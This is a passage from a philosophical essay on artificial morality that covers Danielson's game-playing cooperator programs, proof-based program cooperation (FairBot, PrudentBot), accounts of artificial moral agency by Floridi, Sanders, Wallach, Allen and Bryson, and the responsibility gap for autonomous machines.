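Murray, citing pages 12 to 16 of the book, describes four kinds of player. The unconditional cooperator cooperates with everyone, and the straightforward maximiser defects against everyone. The conditional cooperator, Danielson's programmed version of Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperates with whoever will cooperate with it, including unconditional cooperators. Danielson thought this was a mistake, because an unconditional cooperator will cooperate in any case, so a rational player could get 3 by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating. He therefore introduced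 the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only when the other player's cooperation depends on its own.

Philipps explains the difference with two merchants. The conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at a fair price but doesn't give his goods away. The reciprocally cooperative merchant sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain for it, and overcharges the rest.

The table below gives the payoff (3, 2, 1 or 0) to the player named at the left when it meets each kind of player, including its own. The figures follow from the definitions and are not results from Danielson's tournaments.

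| | Unconditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Straightforward maximiser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Straightforward maximiser | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both discriminating cooperators beat the straightforward maximiser, which supports Gauthier's main claim. But the reciprocal cooperator leads only because it exploits the unconditional cooperator. Without that player, the reciprocal and conditional cooperators tie at 5, and the straightforward maximiser scores 3.

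The same cell shows where restraint lowers a player's score, since a conditional cooperator that meets an unconditional one takes 2 when it could have 3. In its other cooperative meetings it gives up nothing it could have had, because if it were programmed to take the 3, the other player would have read this in its code and defected. The reciprocal cooperator holds back only in these other meetings. It is restrained in the sense that it cooperates where defecting would score higher if the other player's move stayed the same, but the other player would then defect too.

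Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Danielson answered him partly in moral terms, by asking what a whole society of each kind of agent would be like. Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, and straightforward maximisers prey on those unconditional cooperators. Philipps compares this reasoning to that of a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes.

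The payoffs support the first part of this. Suppose a population contains only conditional and unconditional cooperators. Everyone gets 2 in every meeting, so the unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. Let x be their share. A lone straightforward maximiser who arrives gets 3 from them and 1 from the rest, an average of 1 + 2x, so it does better than the residents once x is more than half. A lone reciprocal cooperator would get 2 + x, which beats the residents' 2 as long as there are any unconditional cooperators. As reciprocal cooperators spread, unconditional cooperators become less common, because they get 0 whenever they meet a reciprocal cooperator. A society with some reciprocal cooperators is therefore better defended against straightforward maximisers, but its most generous members do worse.

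It is less certain that reciprocal cooperation is the more rational policy. Philipps points out that bargaining takes time. He cites Max Weber's observation that American department stores flourished by offering everyone the lowest feasible price, so that nobody had to haggle, and that the motives for this were originally religious and moral. A program also has to do some work to find out whether another's cooperation is conditional. If this extra test lowers a reciprocal cooperator's payoff by c units per meeting, its advantage over a conditional cooperator falls from x to x − c. The reciprocal cooperator does best when there are many unconditional cooperators to exploit, but its success tends to eliminate them. As their number falls, so does x, and at some point the test is no longer worthwhile.

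These agents' strategies also don't transfer easily to Chicken. A conditional cooperator that meets a player who always defects will defect too and get 0, when it could have got 1 by giving way. Philipps agrees with Danielson that Chicken matters to morality as much as the prisoner's dilemma does, and finds fewer kinds of behaviour in it that are both moral and rational.

### Two players who wait for each other

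The table assumes, as Murray does, that two reciprocal cooperators would cooperate with each other, but this is not obvious. Each cooperates only if the other's cooperation depends on its own, so each must work out what the other would do before deciding what to do itself.

Murray describes a version of this difficulty for Gauthier's agent. Program A cooperates with B only if B cooperates with A, and B has the same rule. A computer that applied these rules by running each program to see what it does would never finish, because each program's move depends on the other's. Both cooperating would be consistent with the rules, but so would both defecting. Philipps thinks that conditional cooperators can avoid this problem because either can safely cooperate first, since the other will follow. That seems right if one of them can move first, but if they move simultaneously, something else has to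 determine whether they both cooperate or both defect.

The problem is more fundamental with reciprocal cooperators, and Philipps explains why by sorting rules into levels. At level zero, a player either cooperates or defects unconditionally, so there are two rules. A level-one rule specifies a response to each of those two behaviours, which makes four possible rules. Gauthier's rule, to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, is one of them. A level-two rule specifies a response to each of the four level-one rules, so there are 16 level-two rules and, by the same reasoning, 65,536 at level three.

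Danielson's reciprocal cooperator follows a level-two rule, which is to cooperate with anyone who follows Gauthier's rule and defect against everyone else. Nobody could write this rule at level one, because a conditional and an unconditional cooperator may behave identically towards a given player and be distinguishable only by their rules. A player who agreed with Gauthier that Danielson's agent is a monster could use a rule one level up, which defects against that agent and cooperates with everyone else.

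Philipps shows that these rules are related, because crossing some of them produces others. He writes each rule as a string of responses, cuts two strings at the same place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. Crossing "always cooperate" with "always defect" in this way produces Gauthier's rule and the rule of the Bully from Chicken. Crossing those two at the next level produces Danielson's rule. A more reflective kind of Bully, who recognises other Bullies, differs from the reciprocal cooperator only in giving way to a player who always defects. The two behave alike towards everybody else, although the reciprocal cooperator is Danielson's candidate for a moral agent.

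A player with a level-two rule can deal with any level-one player. But when two reciprocal cooperators meet, each faces a level-two player, which its rule doesn't cover. Neither can safely cooperate first, because the other would take it for an unconditional cooperator and exploit it. If both therefore defect, the reciprocal cooperator's total in the table drops from 8 to 7, which ties it with the conditional cooperator. Without unconditional cooperators, it gets 4 and the conditional cooperator gets 5. Danielson's case for his agent therefore depends on finding a way for two reciprocal cooperators to cooperate.

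Philipps proposes that two players with the same rule should cooperate by default when the rule doesn't determine what they should do. He describes this principle as morally ambiguous because it amounts to professional solidarity, which crooks can practise as well as honest people. He says Danielson had already suggested a similar but more restricted principle on pages 79 to 81 of the book.

The default works, but like IsMeBot, the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, it requires someone to define what counts as the same rule. Philipps's short strings can be compared letter by letter, but two computer programs can carry out the same rule with quite different code, and no general method can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. The default is also less trustworthy, because under it a player cooperates on the basis of a resemblance, without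 any evidence of what the other will do.

### Cooperation by proof

In 2014, Barasz and colleagues' work on robust cooperation showed how programs could decide whether to cooperate without comparing their code. Their simplest program, FairBot, takes the other program's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

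Two FairBots do not get stuck in the way Murray's programs do. It looks consistent for neither to find a proof and both to defect, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 rules this out.

1. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. Suppose there is a proof of S. It follows that there is a proof that each one cooperates, so each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate itself. In that case S is true.
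3. So if S is provable, S is true. This follows from the two programs' code, and the formal system in which they search for proofs is strong enough to prove it.
4. Löb's theorem says that if such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.
5. There is therefore a proof of S. Each program finds what it is looking for, and both cooperate.

Step 4 is surprising. Löb showed that a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only when it can prove the statement itself, whereas one might expect it to be able to prove this for every statement. The circularity that left Murray's programs waiting for each other is enough to make programs that look for proofs cooperate.

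A defector cannot exploit FairBot, because a sound system cannot prove the false claim that the defector will cooperate. FairBot does cooperate with unconditional cooperators, since their cooperation is easy to prove. It is in effect a conditional cooperator that never gets stuck in a loop.

PrudentBot is the counterpart of Danielson's agent. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot exploits it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass. Proving that FairBot would defect against a defector requires knowing that FairBot's search will not find a false proof. This amounts to knowing that the proof system is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot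 therefore runs its second search in a slightly stronger system that assumes the first is consistent.

Replacing the reciprocal and conditional cooperators in the table with PrudentBot and FairBot leaves the totals at 8 and 7, and the 2 that reciprocal cooperators get from one another no longer depends on a default rule. PrudentBot differs slightly from the agent Danielson described, because it checks how the other program treats defectors, whereas his agent cooperates only if the other's cooperation depends on its own. PrudentBot would therefore cooperate with a program that recognises the one that always defects by its code and cooperates with all others, even though PrudentBot could have defected and got 3.

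No program does best against every opponent. Someone could write an opponent that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with defectors. An unconditional cooperator would score 2 against it, and PrudentBot would score 1. Whether PrudentBot does better than other programs depends on who else is playing, as it did for Gauthier's constrained maximiser, even when the players are transparent to each other.

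FairBot as described is also impractical, because it defects only if none of infinitely many proofs will do, and no real computer can check them all. A real program would have to give up after proofs of a certain length. The 2016 work on a bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that programs limited in this way can still cooperate if their limits are large enough. A sufficiently short proof of cooperation then exists, and each program finds it without tracing the other's whole search, which could take longer than its own limit allows. The result holds for programs with different code and different limits. However, a program might still have to get through an enormous number of possible proofs to play one move of a simple game.

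Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, consider a version of FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. When two of these programs meet, both defect, although they sound more trusting than FairBot and one would probably expect them to cooperate. The reasoning is the same as before, with S as the statement that both programs defect. If there were a proof of S, each program would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof. Designers should be careful, because a program whose code looks generous can lead to the worse outcome, and somebody who judged it by its apparent attitude would get its behaviour wrong.

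Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust Program Equilibrium*, gives a method that uses no proofs and needs much less computation. His program cooperates with some small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs, A and B, meet, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, with a 5 per cent chance at each stage that the chain ends in cooperation. On average it ends after about 20 stages, and every program in the chain then copies the cooperation back to the start. A defector can exploit the program one time in 20, but in the prisoner's dilemma above it would average only 1.1, compared with the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

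These results repair the weakest point in Danielson's argument by showing that programs can cooperate conditionally without circularity and without having to recognise copies of themselves. But the results depend on a great deal of transparency. Gauthier's people were only translucent, and a program on somebody else's computer may be too, even if language models can now read one another's programs. This is because the owner can display one program's code while running a different program.

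### Danielson's later findings

Danielson stopped claiming that one kind of agent was best. In his encyclopedia entry, *Artificial Morality*, he describes early writers, including himself in his 1992 book, as expecting ethics to solve problems that are impossible according to game theory, such as cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. Later writers, he says, expected less and moved from looking for the best principle to the harder task of choosing among many workable ones. He also gives up any assumption that a successful program must help explain people. A chess computer can play superbly without thinking as human players do, and an effective ethical program might likewise explain nothing about human ethics.

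Danielson had tested reciprocity further in *Competition among cooperators* (2002). Experiments on bargaining and on contributions to shared goods had suggested that people treat others better or worse depending on how altruistic those others seem, which neither selfishness nor plain altruism explains. The economists Sethi and Somanathan had shown that many such reciprocal preferences can survive evolution, and conjectured that fewer would survive if reciprocators had to compete with one another. Danielson built evolutionary simulations of various games, with agents whose reciprocal preferences could differ.

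Danielson found in his simulations that reciprocity was necessary but not sufficient for optimal cooperation. In some simulations the agents raced for the "moral high ground", and in others their preferences changed in unstable cycles. When he gave the agents explicit mechanisms for reciprocating, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others.

The round-robin table suggests why one might expect this. Once the unconditional cooperators have gone, reciprocal and conditional cooperators earn the same, so neither tends to drive out the other and the population can stay mixed. If testing lowers an agent's payoff, the agents that test least do better while there are no exploiters to catch, and exploiters then have agents to exploit again. The table is much simpler than Danielson's models and cannot explain his hierarchies, but in both, no single reciprocal strategy wins permanently.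 Danielson expected that interactions built on reciprocity would be complex, less than optimal and hard to change.

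## Moral agency without a mind, and the question of responsibility

If Danielson's programs are moral at all, it is because of how they treat other players. Other functional accounts of moral agency do not use games. The best known is *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), in which Floridi and Sanders argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

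They start from what they call levels of abstraction. Choosing a level means choosing which features of a thing to observe, and the choice affects how one classifies it. A tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a farmer. Whether something is an agent also depends on the level, and Floridi and Sanders recommend one at which observers look for three features:

- Interactivity: the thing responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
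- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A thing that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable is an agent, and it is a moral agent if its actions can also cause moral good or evil. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, report how Floridi applies this test. A stone has none of the three features. A pendulum is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable, while a thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. A program that screens job applicants' CVs appears to have all three, so it can count as a moral agent.

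In the main example, two agents, H and W, look after a hospital patient. Both record her condition, act without waiting for instructions, and revise their procedures when treatments succeed or fail. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other a program, but an observer at this level cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if either is a moral agent, both are.

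The example is less persuasive than it looks, because the description leaves out everything that might distinguish H from W. An observer who recorded only height and hair colour couldn't tell a man from a waxwork, but that would be no reason to think the waxwork was alive. Floridi and Sanders leave out mental states because nobody has reliable access to anyone else's. This is a good reason to be cautious about what goes on in H and W, but it doesn't show that what goes on in them is irrelevant.

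The chosen level also determines what makes an agent good or evil. Morality is a threshold on the observable features, and for software it can be a number. Suppose the only observable is the size of each dose of a drug and the threshold is 40 milligrams. An agent that gives doses of 25, 30 and 38 milligrams is morally good, because every dose is within the threshold. An agent that gives 25, 30 and 41 is morally evil, because one violation is enough. Few people could meet that standard. The agent doesn't have to know the threshold or agree with it. Fabio Fossa, a contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), points out that this notion of moral agency leaves open who decides what is good or evil.

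### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

In *Moral Machines* (2008), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen pay more attention to what a machine can take into account. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) explains that they rate machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. They use "autonomy" mainly to mean working without direct human oversight. A machine can score high on one scale and low on the other.

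| | Little ethical sensitivity | Much ethical sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Little autonomy | Hammer | Program that teaches medical ethics |
| Much autonomy | Aircraft autopilot | Normal adult human |

A child safety lock has a little ethical sensitivity, but its designers supplied all of it. Wallach and Allen call this operational morality. A machine has functional morality if it can assess and respond to moral problems itself, for instance by changing its behavior when it might cause harm. A care robot that weighed a patient's privacy against the risk that she had fallen would be an example. Full moral agency requires much more autonomy and ethical sensitivity.

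Danielson's agents fit neither account well. His conditional cooperator is interactive, but it does nothing until it meets another player, and it always applies the same rule. Anyone who reads its code can see that it is neither autonomous nor adaptable in Floridi and Sanders's sense. Someone who saw only its moves might disagree, because it treats different players differently and could appear to be learning.

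Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, base an objection on this difference between the user's and the designer's view of a program. If a fixed table of rules controls a program, its designer knows this even when its users don't. Grodzinsky et al. conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They think the designer is still responsible even if the program can rewrite its whole table, because the designer's constraints affect how the program changes.

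In another respect, Floridi and Sanders require less than Danielson, since they don't require restraint. On their account, a program that learned to defraud pensioners would be an evil moral agent even if it never gave up anything for anyone. This lets them call a thoroughly selfish agent evil, which is harder for accounts that define morality by the shared benefit it produces.

Unlike Danielson, Wallach and Allen require a machine to be able to take account of harm. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator exploits players who would cooperate with it anyway, and its rule takes no account of the harm to them. But Wallach and Allen don't require the machine to give anything up. The care robot could have functional morality even if it had no payoff of its own to sacrifice.

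### Accountability without blame

It seems silly to blame a program, and Floridi and Sanders agree that people shouldn't. They separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is morally accountable for something if it is the source of that thing and the thing can cause good or evil. To be responsible as well, and so open to praise and blame, the agent must have the right intentional states. If W had killed the patient, it would have been accountable for her death but not to blame, though the hospital could still censure or reprogram it. Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, instead treats accountability and responsibility as the same thing and thinks that it requires consciousness.

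The distinction is useful when a program causes an accident and no person is at fault. This can happen when several teams write a program with parts bought from other companies. Calling the accident just bad luck would be misleading, because the program caused it and may cause another. The distinction lets Floridi and Sanders name the program as the source of the evil and stop looking for a guilty person.

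Critics reply that something can be a source of evil without being a moral agent. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri argue that a program for hiring staff or diagnosing illness can have morally important effects without understanding justice or harm, so its behaviour is not moral action. In their view, Floridi's criteria widen the concept of moral agency by removing most of its content. Brey (2014) offers an alternative that lets ethicists study the moral role of artefacts without calling them moral agents.

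Nobody thinks of a population of flu viruses as a moral agent, yet it seems to have all three features. It responds to its hosts' immune systems, mutates without any particular stimulus, and evolves new ways of infecting people. It also causes harm. Floridi and Sanders already count animals and organisations as possible moral agents, so perhaps they would accept the virus too, but the virus does nothing wrong. An agent that meets their definition can cause good or evil, but it may not be able to act rightly or wrongly. Their moral agents are what Moor called ethical impact agents, with autonomy and adaptability added.

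They could answer that wrongdoing without blame is familiar. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because somebody mislabelled the bottle has done the wrong thing, but she isn't to blame. However, the nurse has an excuse, and people could have blamed her if she had ignored a correct label. W never needs an excuse, because nobody could rightly blame it whatever it did. It is closer to a toddler who pushes another child off a wall. People tell the toddler that this was wrong, but largely because they expect that he will one day be able to understand why.

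Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, discuss an even weaker position, held by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. On the Andersons' view, a machine can do the morally correct thing if its action conforms to an acceptable principle and it can cite that principle as justification, while intentionality and free will matter only for responsibility. Behdadi and Munthe object that when a moral agent does something wrong, people normally attribute the wrongness to the agent as well as to the action. Floridi and Sanders preserve some of that connection by calling the machine a source of evil, but the Andersons preserve none of it.

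### The responsibility gap

If machines can do wrong without being to blame, there may be wrongs for which nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias described this responsibility gap in 2004. The manufacturer of a learning machine cannot predict everything the machine will do, so it seems unfair to hold the manufacturer responsible, and the machine isn't responsible either.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the standard case. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, he would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame in the aircraft's case:

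- The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets and taken all reasonable care to prevent this.
- The commanding officer gave it orders, but the orders didn't determine which targets it chose.
- The aircraft itself could lose its liberty or be destroyed, but Sparrow doubts that this would be punishment unless it suffered in a way that would trouble us if it were innocent.

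If the aircraft could suffer like that, sending it to war in place of soldiers would only endanger someone else who mattered morally. Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons is unjust, because we owe even our enemies someone who will accept responsibility for their deaths.

Champagne and Tonkens have proposed that a person could close the gap by accepting responsibility in advance. Commanders might, for example, agree to answer for whatever their robots do. This guarantees that somebody will answer for any deaths the robots cause, but it doesn't make that person deserve blame, and the gap remains if nobody volunteers.

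Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller instead compare the robot to a bridge. Engineers who correctly built a bridge to withstand a 500-year storm are not to blame if a 1,000-year storm destroys it. They argue that an army may similarly deploy robots if the robots endanger non-combatants less than human soldiers would and the danger is as low as technology allows. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that the same reasoning would excuse a very well-trained soldier who chose to commit a war crime. The objection is fair if the robot chooses as the soldier does, but a defender of the comparison can deny that it does.

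### Robots that respond to criticism

The essay in The Gradient defends holding the robot itself responsible, an option Sparrow rejected. Any robot that works among people will make mistakes, and fixed rules can't prepare it for everything people do, so to be useful it must learn from criticism. Guilt helps people correct errors, because blame leads them to see a situation differently next time. The essay proposes an equivalent called machine guilt, which doesn't require the robot to feel anything. The robot must represent that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations must change how it evaluates similar actions in future.

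The essay then argues that someone deserves blame when blaming them can serve its purpose, which is to mark an action as wrong and invite the wrongdoer to acknowledge this. A robot with machine guilt can perform wrong actions, recognise criticism of them, and tell its critics that it is changing. It can therefore deserve blame within the kind of task engineers trained it for. Punishment by definition harms the person punished, so the essay uses the term "punishment*" for doing the same things to a robot that can't be harmed, such as disabling it to express condemnation. It claims that punishment* could still teach, deter, communicate condemnation and restore trust.

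This account is more demanding than Floridi and Sanders's because it excludes agents that can't acknowledge a fault, such as a flu virus. It also fits the functional account of morality well. If praise and blame help keep people cooperating, an agent that adjusts its conduct in response to them takes part in one of the ways morality performs its function.

But machine guilt may be too easy to achieve. An email filter that learns from its user's corrections can represent that it misclassified a message, give some mistakes more weight than others, and change how it treats similar messages. If the messages were about moral matters, the filter would have most of what the essay requires, yet few people would say it deserved blame. It cannot judge whether a correction is justified. A robot that accepted every criticism could learn from a brutal commander that shooting prisoners is right. People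 who take blame seriously sometimes reject it, and a robot would probably have to do the same before its acceptance meant much.

A threat of punishment can deter a robot only if the robot has goals that the punishment would set back, whereas criticism can teach even a robot with nothing to lose. Sparrow allows that advanced robots might have such goals. But such a robot would have a reason to avoid being caught as well as to avoid doing wrong, which again puts it in Gyges's position. The essay concedes that engineers could instead build robots that correct themselves without any punishment as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong, in which case punishing them would mainly benefit humans.

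### Bryson's case against responsible machines

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson accepts a functional account of ethics but reaches the opposite conclusion. She defines ethics as all the behaviours that maintain a society, including those that give it a distinct identity, and a moral agent as something that a society holds responsible for its actions. On these definitions, whether machines are moral agents is partly a question of what kind of society people want.

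Her account doesn't equate ethics with every member of a group restraining itself. She describes research on yeast in which one strain uses its own resources to make enzymes that digest food for all the cells nearby, while another eats the food without contributing. The first strain makes more enzyme than is efficient and the second makes too little, and a population with both can use the available food better than either strain alone. Members who contribute less can help sustain a group, so an agent's restraint is a poor guide to its effect on the group.

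Bryson agrees that machines can take moral actions. An agent takes a moral action if it has more than one option, its society regards one option as more beneficial than the others, and the agent can recognise that option and act on this. A well-trained dog can do this, and engineers can build machines that can too. But society still has to decide who is responsible for the action. Parents are responsible for small children and owners for their dogs. Bryson recommends holding a machine's owner or operator responsible, or its manufacturer if it malfunctions.

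Bryson judges such decisions by whether the resulting system of ethics is coherent and avoids needlessly disrupting existing norms. Machines differ from children because people decide what machines will be like before making them, so makers who assign responsibility to the machine are disowning part of their own work. She doesn't accept that learning makes a machine too unpredictable for its makers to be responsible for it, because engineers understand the general principles of machine learning and can test what a system does. She compares choosing not to find out how a system works to wilful negligence.

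Holding machines responsible could also benefit companies, which could transfer their liabilities to a machine that had few assets. Imprisoning or bankrupting the machine would deter nobody. To make sanctions work, engineers would have to build machines that could suffer from them, and Bryson thinks it would be wrong to do this when they can avoid it.

The liability argument is the most persuasive part of her case, because a legal arrangement that lets companies escape liability for the harm they cause would weaken the cooperation that ethics is supposed to sustain. The argument from control is less secure. Bryson admits that treating a very complex and opaque machine as a moral agent might one day be the simplest way to control it, and that its benefits might be worth some loss of human responsibility. She says only that nobody has yet shown that this is necessary. Evidence about how well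 makers can predict and correct their machines could therefore change her conclusion without changing her account of ethics.

Her definition of a moral agent has its own problem. If a moral agent is whatever a society holds responsible, a society can choose its moral agents unwisely but can't be mistaken about what they are. Medieval courts that tried pigs for murder would have made the pigs moral agents by doing so. Most people would say the courts were wrong about pigs, whatever procedures they followed.

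### Behdadi and Munthe's change of question

Behdadi and Munthe recommend that philosophers stop asking what makes something a moral agent and instead ask how far artificial agents should take part in practices that normally presuppose moral agency, such as holding one another responsible. They think writers on artificial moral agency mean such different things by the term that many of them don't really disagree, and that agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle what to do with robots.

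An institution can hold a program responsible in some ways and not others without deciding whether it is a moral agent. A hospital might let staff question a triage program's recommendations, require it to give reasons, and suspend it after a serious mistake, while making a doctor liable for the results. As the program became more independent, the hospital could give it a larger role, much as parents give a growing child more responsibility.

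Any rule for admitting participants faces what Behdadi and Munthe call a demarcation problem. A rule strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some humans who ought to be included, such as people with intellectual disabilities, but loosening it to include all those people may also admit machines that there is no comparable ethical reason to include. Behdadi and Munthe don't claim to know how serious the problem is.

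Asking whether to blame an artificial agent leads back to the question of whether it has a mind. Suppose that blaming a triage program made the staff more careful. If that were sufficient reason to blame it, a similar benefit could justify blaming infants, which Behdadi and Munthe recognise as a problem for theories that base responsibility on its social value. The natural reply is that infants don't deserve blame because they can't understand what they have done. But then anyone deciding whether to blame the program must ask what it understands, and whether that is enough for it to deserve blame. Behdadi and Munthe accept that avoiding this question would take a separate argument against desert.

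Whether their proposal answers the original question thus depends on what moral agency is. For Bryson, deciding which agents a society should hold responsible settles which of them should be moral agents, and there is nothing more to find out. For someone who thinks an action can be wrong even if no practice treats it as wrong, the proposal answers a different question. That question is often more urgent, since a hospital can't wait for philosophers to agree about moral agency before it decides who pays for a mistake.

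### How people judge machines

Psychologists have studied whether people already treat machines as responsible. In a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues, which The Gradient describes, a robot called Robovie judged a game in which participants had to find seven objects. The experimenters made sure everyone found more than seven, but Robovie insisted each participant had found only five. Many participants became annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards, 65 per cent held Robovie at least somewhat accountable. No participants held a vending machine accountable, and most held humans fully accountable.

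People were therefore willing to place a robot between a vending machine and a person. But experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, and 71 per cent of the participants believed that it was acting entirely on its own. Their judgements show how people respond to a machine that seems to act and speak for itself, even if it does neither.

Noh (2025), in *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, conducted a meta-analysis of psychological experiments on the subject and found that people treat certain existing AI systems as moral agents even when they don't think the systems have consciousness or free will. When people hold such a system responsible, they also assign some responsibility to its users, programmers and manufacturers, even when they don't think those people's contributions were wrongful.

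Noh thinks the results support what he calls the functionalist conception of artificial moral agency. On this view, people should regard certain AI systems as moral agents because doing so benefits those the systems affect, and the humans causally accountable for the systems' actions face praise or blame whether or not they intended those actions. This is closer to Bryson's concern with useful practices than to Floridi and Sanders's three features, although Bryson would not regard the systems as moral agents and would hold only the humans responsible.

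The findings matter most to moral functionalists such as Jackson and Pettit, who think that moral terms get their meaning from ordinary moral beliefs. If ordinary people call things moral agents while considering them unconscious, it is harder to claim that consciousness is part of what the term means. A defender of the standard view can answer that people may call a machine "responsible" only in the sense that a faulty brake is responsible for a crash, because it caused it. Robovie's participants seem to have meant more than that, since they argued with the robot, but people also shout at printers, so arguing with a machine may not show that they hold it morally responsible. To separate causal from moral responsibility, an experimenter would have to ask whether the machine deserves anything for what it did, and whether an apology from it would count.

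## Whether restraint for shared benefit is enough for morality

A critic can accept that some artificial agents restrain themselves and that others benefit, but still deny that the restraint is moral. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because he fears losing customers restrains himself, and so does a burglar who splits the loot fairly with his partner, but neither is obviously virtuous.

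### Prudence and the choice of a disposition

Gauthier and Danielson agree with the critic that tit-for-tat is merely selfish, and Philipps reports that Danielson took the same view of the reciprocal altruism that biologists find in animals. A selfish agent's reason to cooperate depends on how likely later rounds are. Suppose that the payoffs are the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0, that the other player uses tit-for-tat, and that each round has a fixed chance of leading to another. If that chance is 60 per cent, an agent that always cooperates expects a total of 5 and one that always defects expects 4.5. At 40 per cent the totals are 3.33 and 3.67, so an agent that cooperated only for the sake of later rounds would stop cooperating.

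A constrained maximiser would go on cooperating even if the chance fell to zero, as long as it expected the other player to cooperate. But it chose that disposition because having it benefits the maximiser. The critic may say that Gauthier has only shifted prudence from the choice of actions to the choice of character.

The best reply is to separate why someone has a disposition from how it works. Parents might bring up their daughter to be honest because honest people do well in business. If she later returns a wallet she could safely have kept, she is honest, whatever her parents' motives were. Likewise, a programmer may care only about winning a tournament, while the program he writes cooperates without calculating whether cooperating benefits it. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the daughter presumably returns the wallet because it belongs to somebody else, while the program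 responds only to what the other player will do.

The reply also needs a limit, because acting on a disposition worth having can be disastrous. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb to make the other his slave, and the victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bully threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition it was rational to acquire, the victim should refuse, even though the bomb will kill them both.

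Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than she would have been without the plan. Cooperating meets this condition, because a payoff of 2 is better than the 1 that a known defector gets, but dying over a coconut does not. The revision makes the theory more sensible and ties restraint more closely to advantage. The agent still accepts 2 when she could take 3, but only because she has already gained from being disposed to cooperate.

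In *Why do people cooperate?*, the economist Ken Binmore (2006) objects to the assumption that others can see what sort of person someone is, which he says game theorists call the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He notes that Darwin considered and rejected the idea that people's faces reliably reveal their strategic dispositions, and that newspapers are full of successful deceit. This is a problem for Gauthier because someone who benefits from looking trustworthy would benefit more by also cheating. We would therefore expect people to get better at faking as others get better at detecting fakes. Gauthier's formula takes the chances of recognition and exploitation as given, so it assumes an outcome to this contest without explaining it.

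Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, makes the related point that, in bargaining, announcing a commitment is not the same as making one. Commitments need something to enforce them, and a theorist who assumes an enforcement mechanism has to explain where it comes from.

Transparency is easy to explain in a tournament of transparent programs, because the organiser runs whatever code the entrants submit and lets the programs read one another's. It is a fact about the game, so Binmore's charge has less force against a claim about machines than against an account of how people came to be moral. But the charge does show that the program gets part of its trustworthiness from the organiser. Hobbes thought people needed a sovereign to make them keep their agreements, and the organiser does something similar by giving the program no chance to break one.

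Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of people who follow rules. Gauthier's formula treats the share of constrained maximisers as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, that share depends on what they choose. This is a serious problem for a social contract among rational people, but less serious for a program that enters a tournament, because the other programs do just follow rules.

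Binmore's own theory would remove the prudence objection. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) argues that fairness norms evolved to select one of the infinitely many efficient equilibria in the repeated game of life that our prehuman ancestors played. An equilibrium requires no self-sacrifice, since each player does best by keeping to it while the others do. On this view, long-run self-interest sustains morality, so relying on self-interest cannot disqualify tit-for-tat.

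Binmore's evidence comes from experiments. Slightly more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. Binmore thinks they are following habits from everyday life, where others can retaliate. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger found something similar among the Orma of East Africa, who contributed generously to a common fund in a game with no penalties. Her assistants had immediately recognised the game as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools, which the village strictly enforces. In Western experiments where people play many times against new opponents, about 90 per cent end up contributing nothing.

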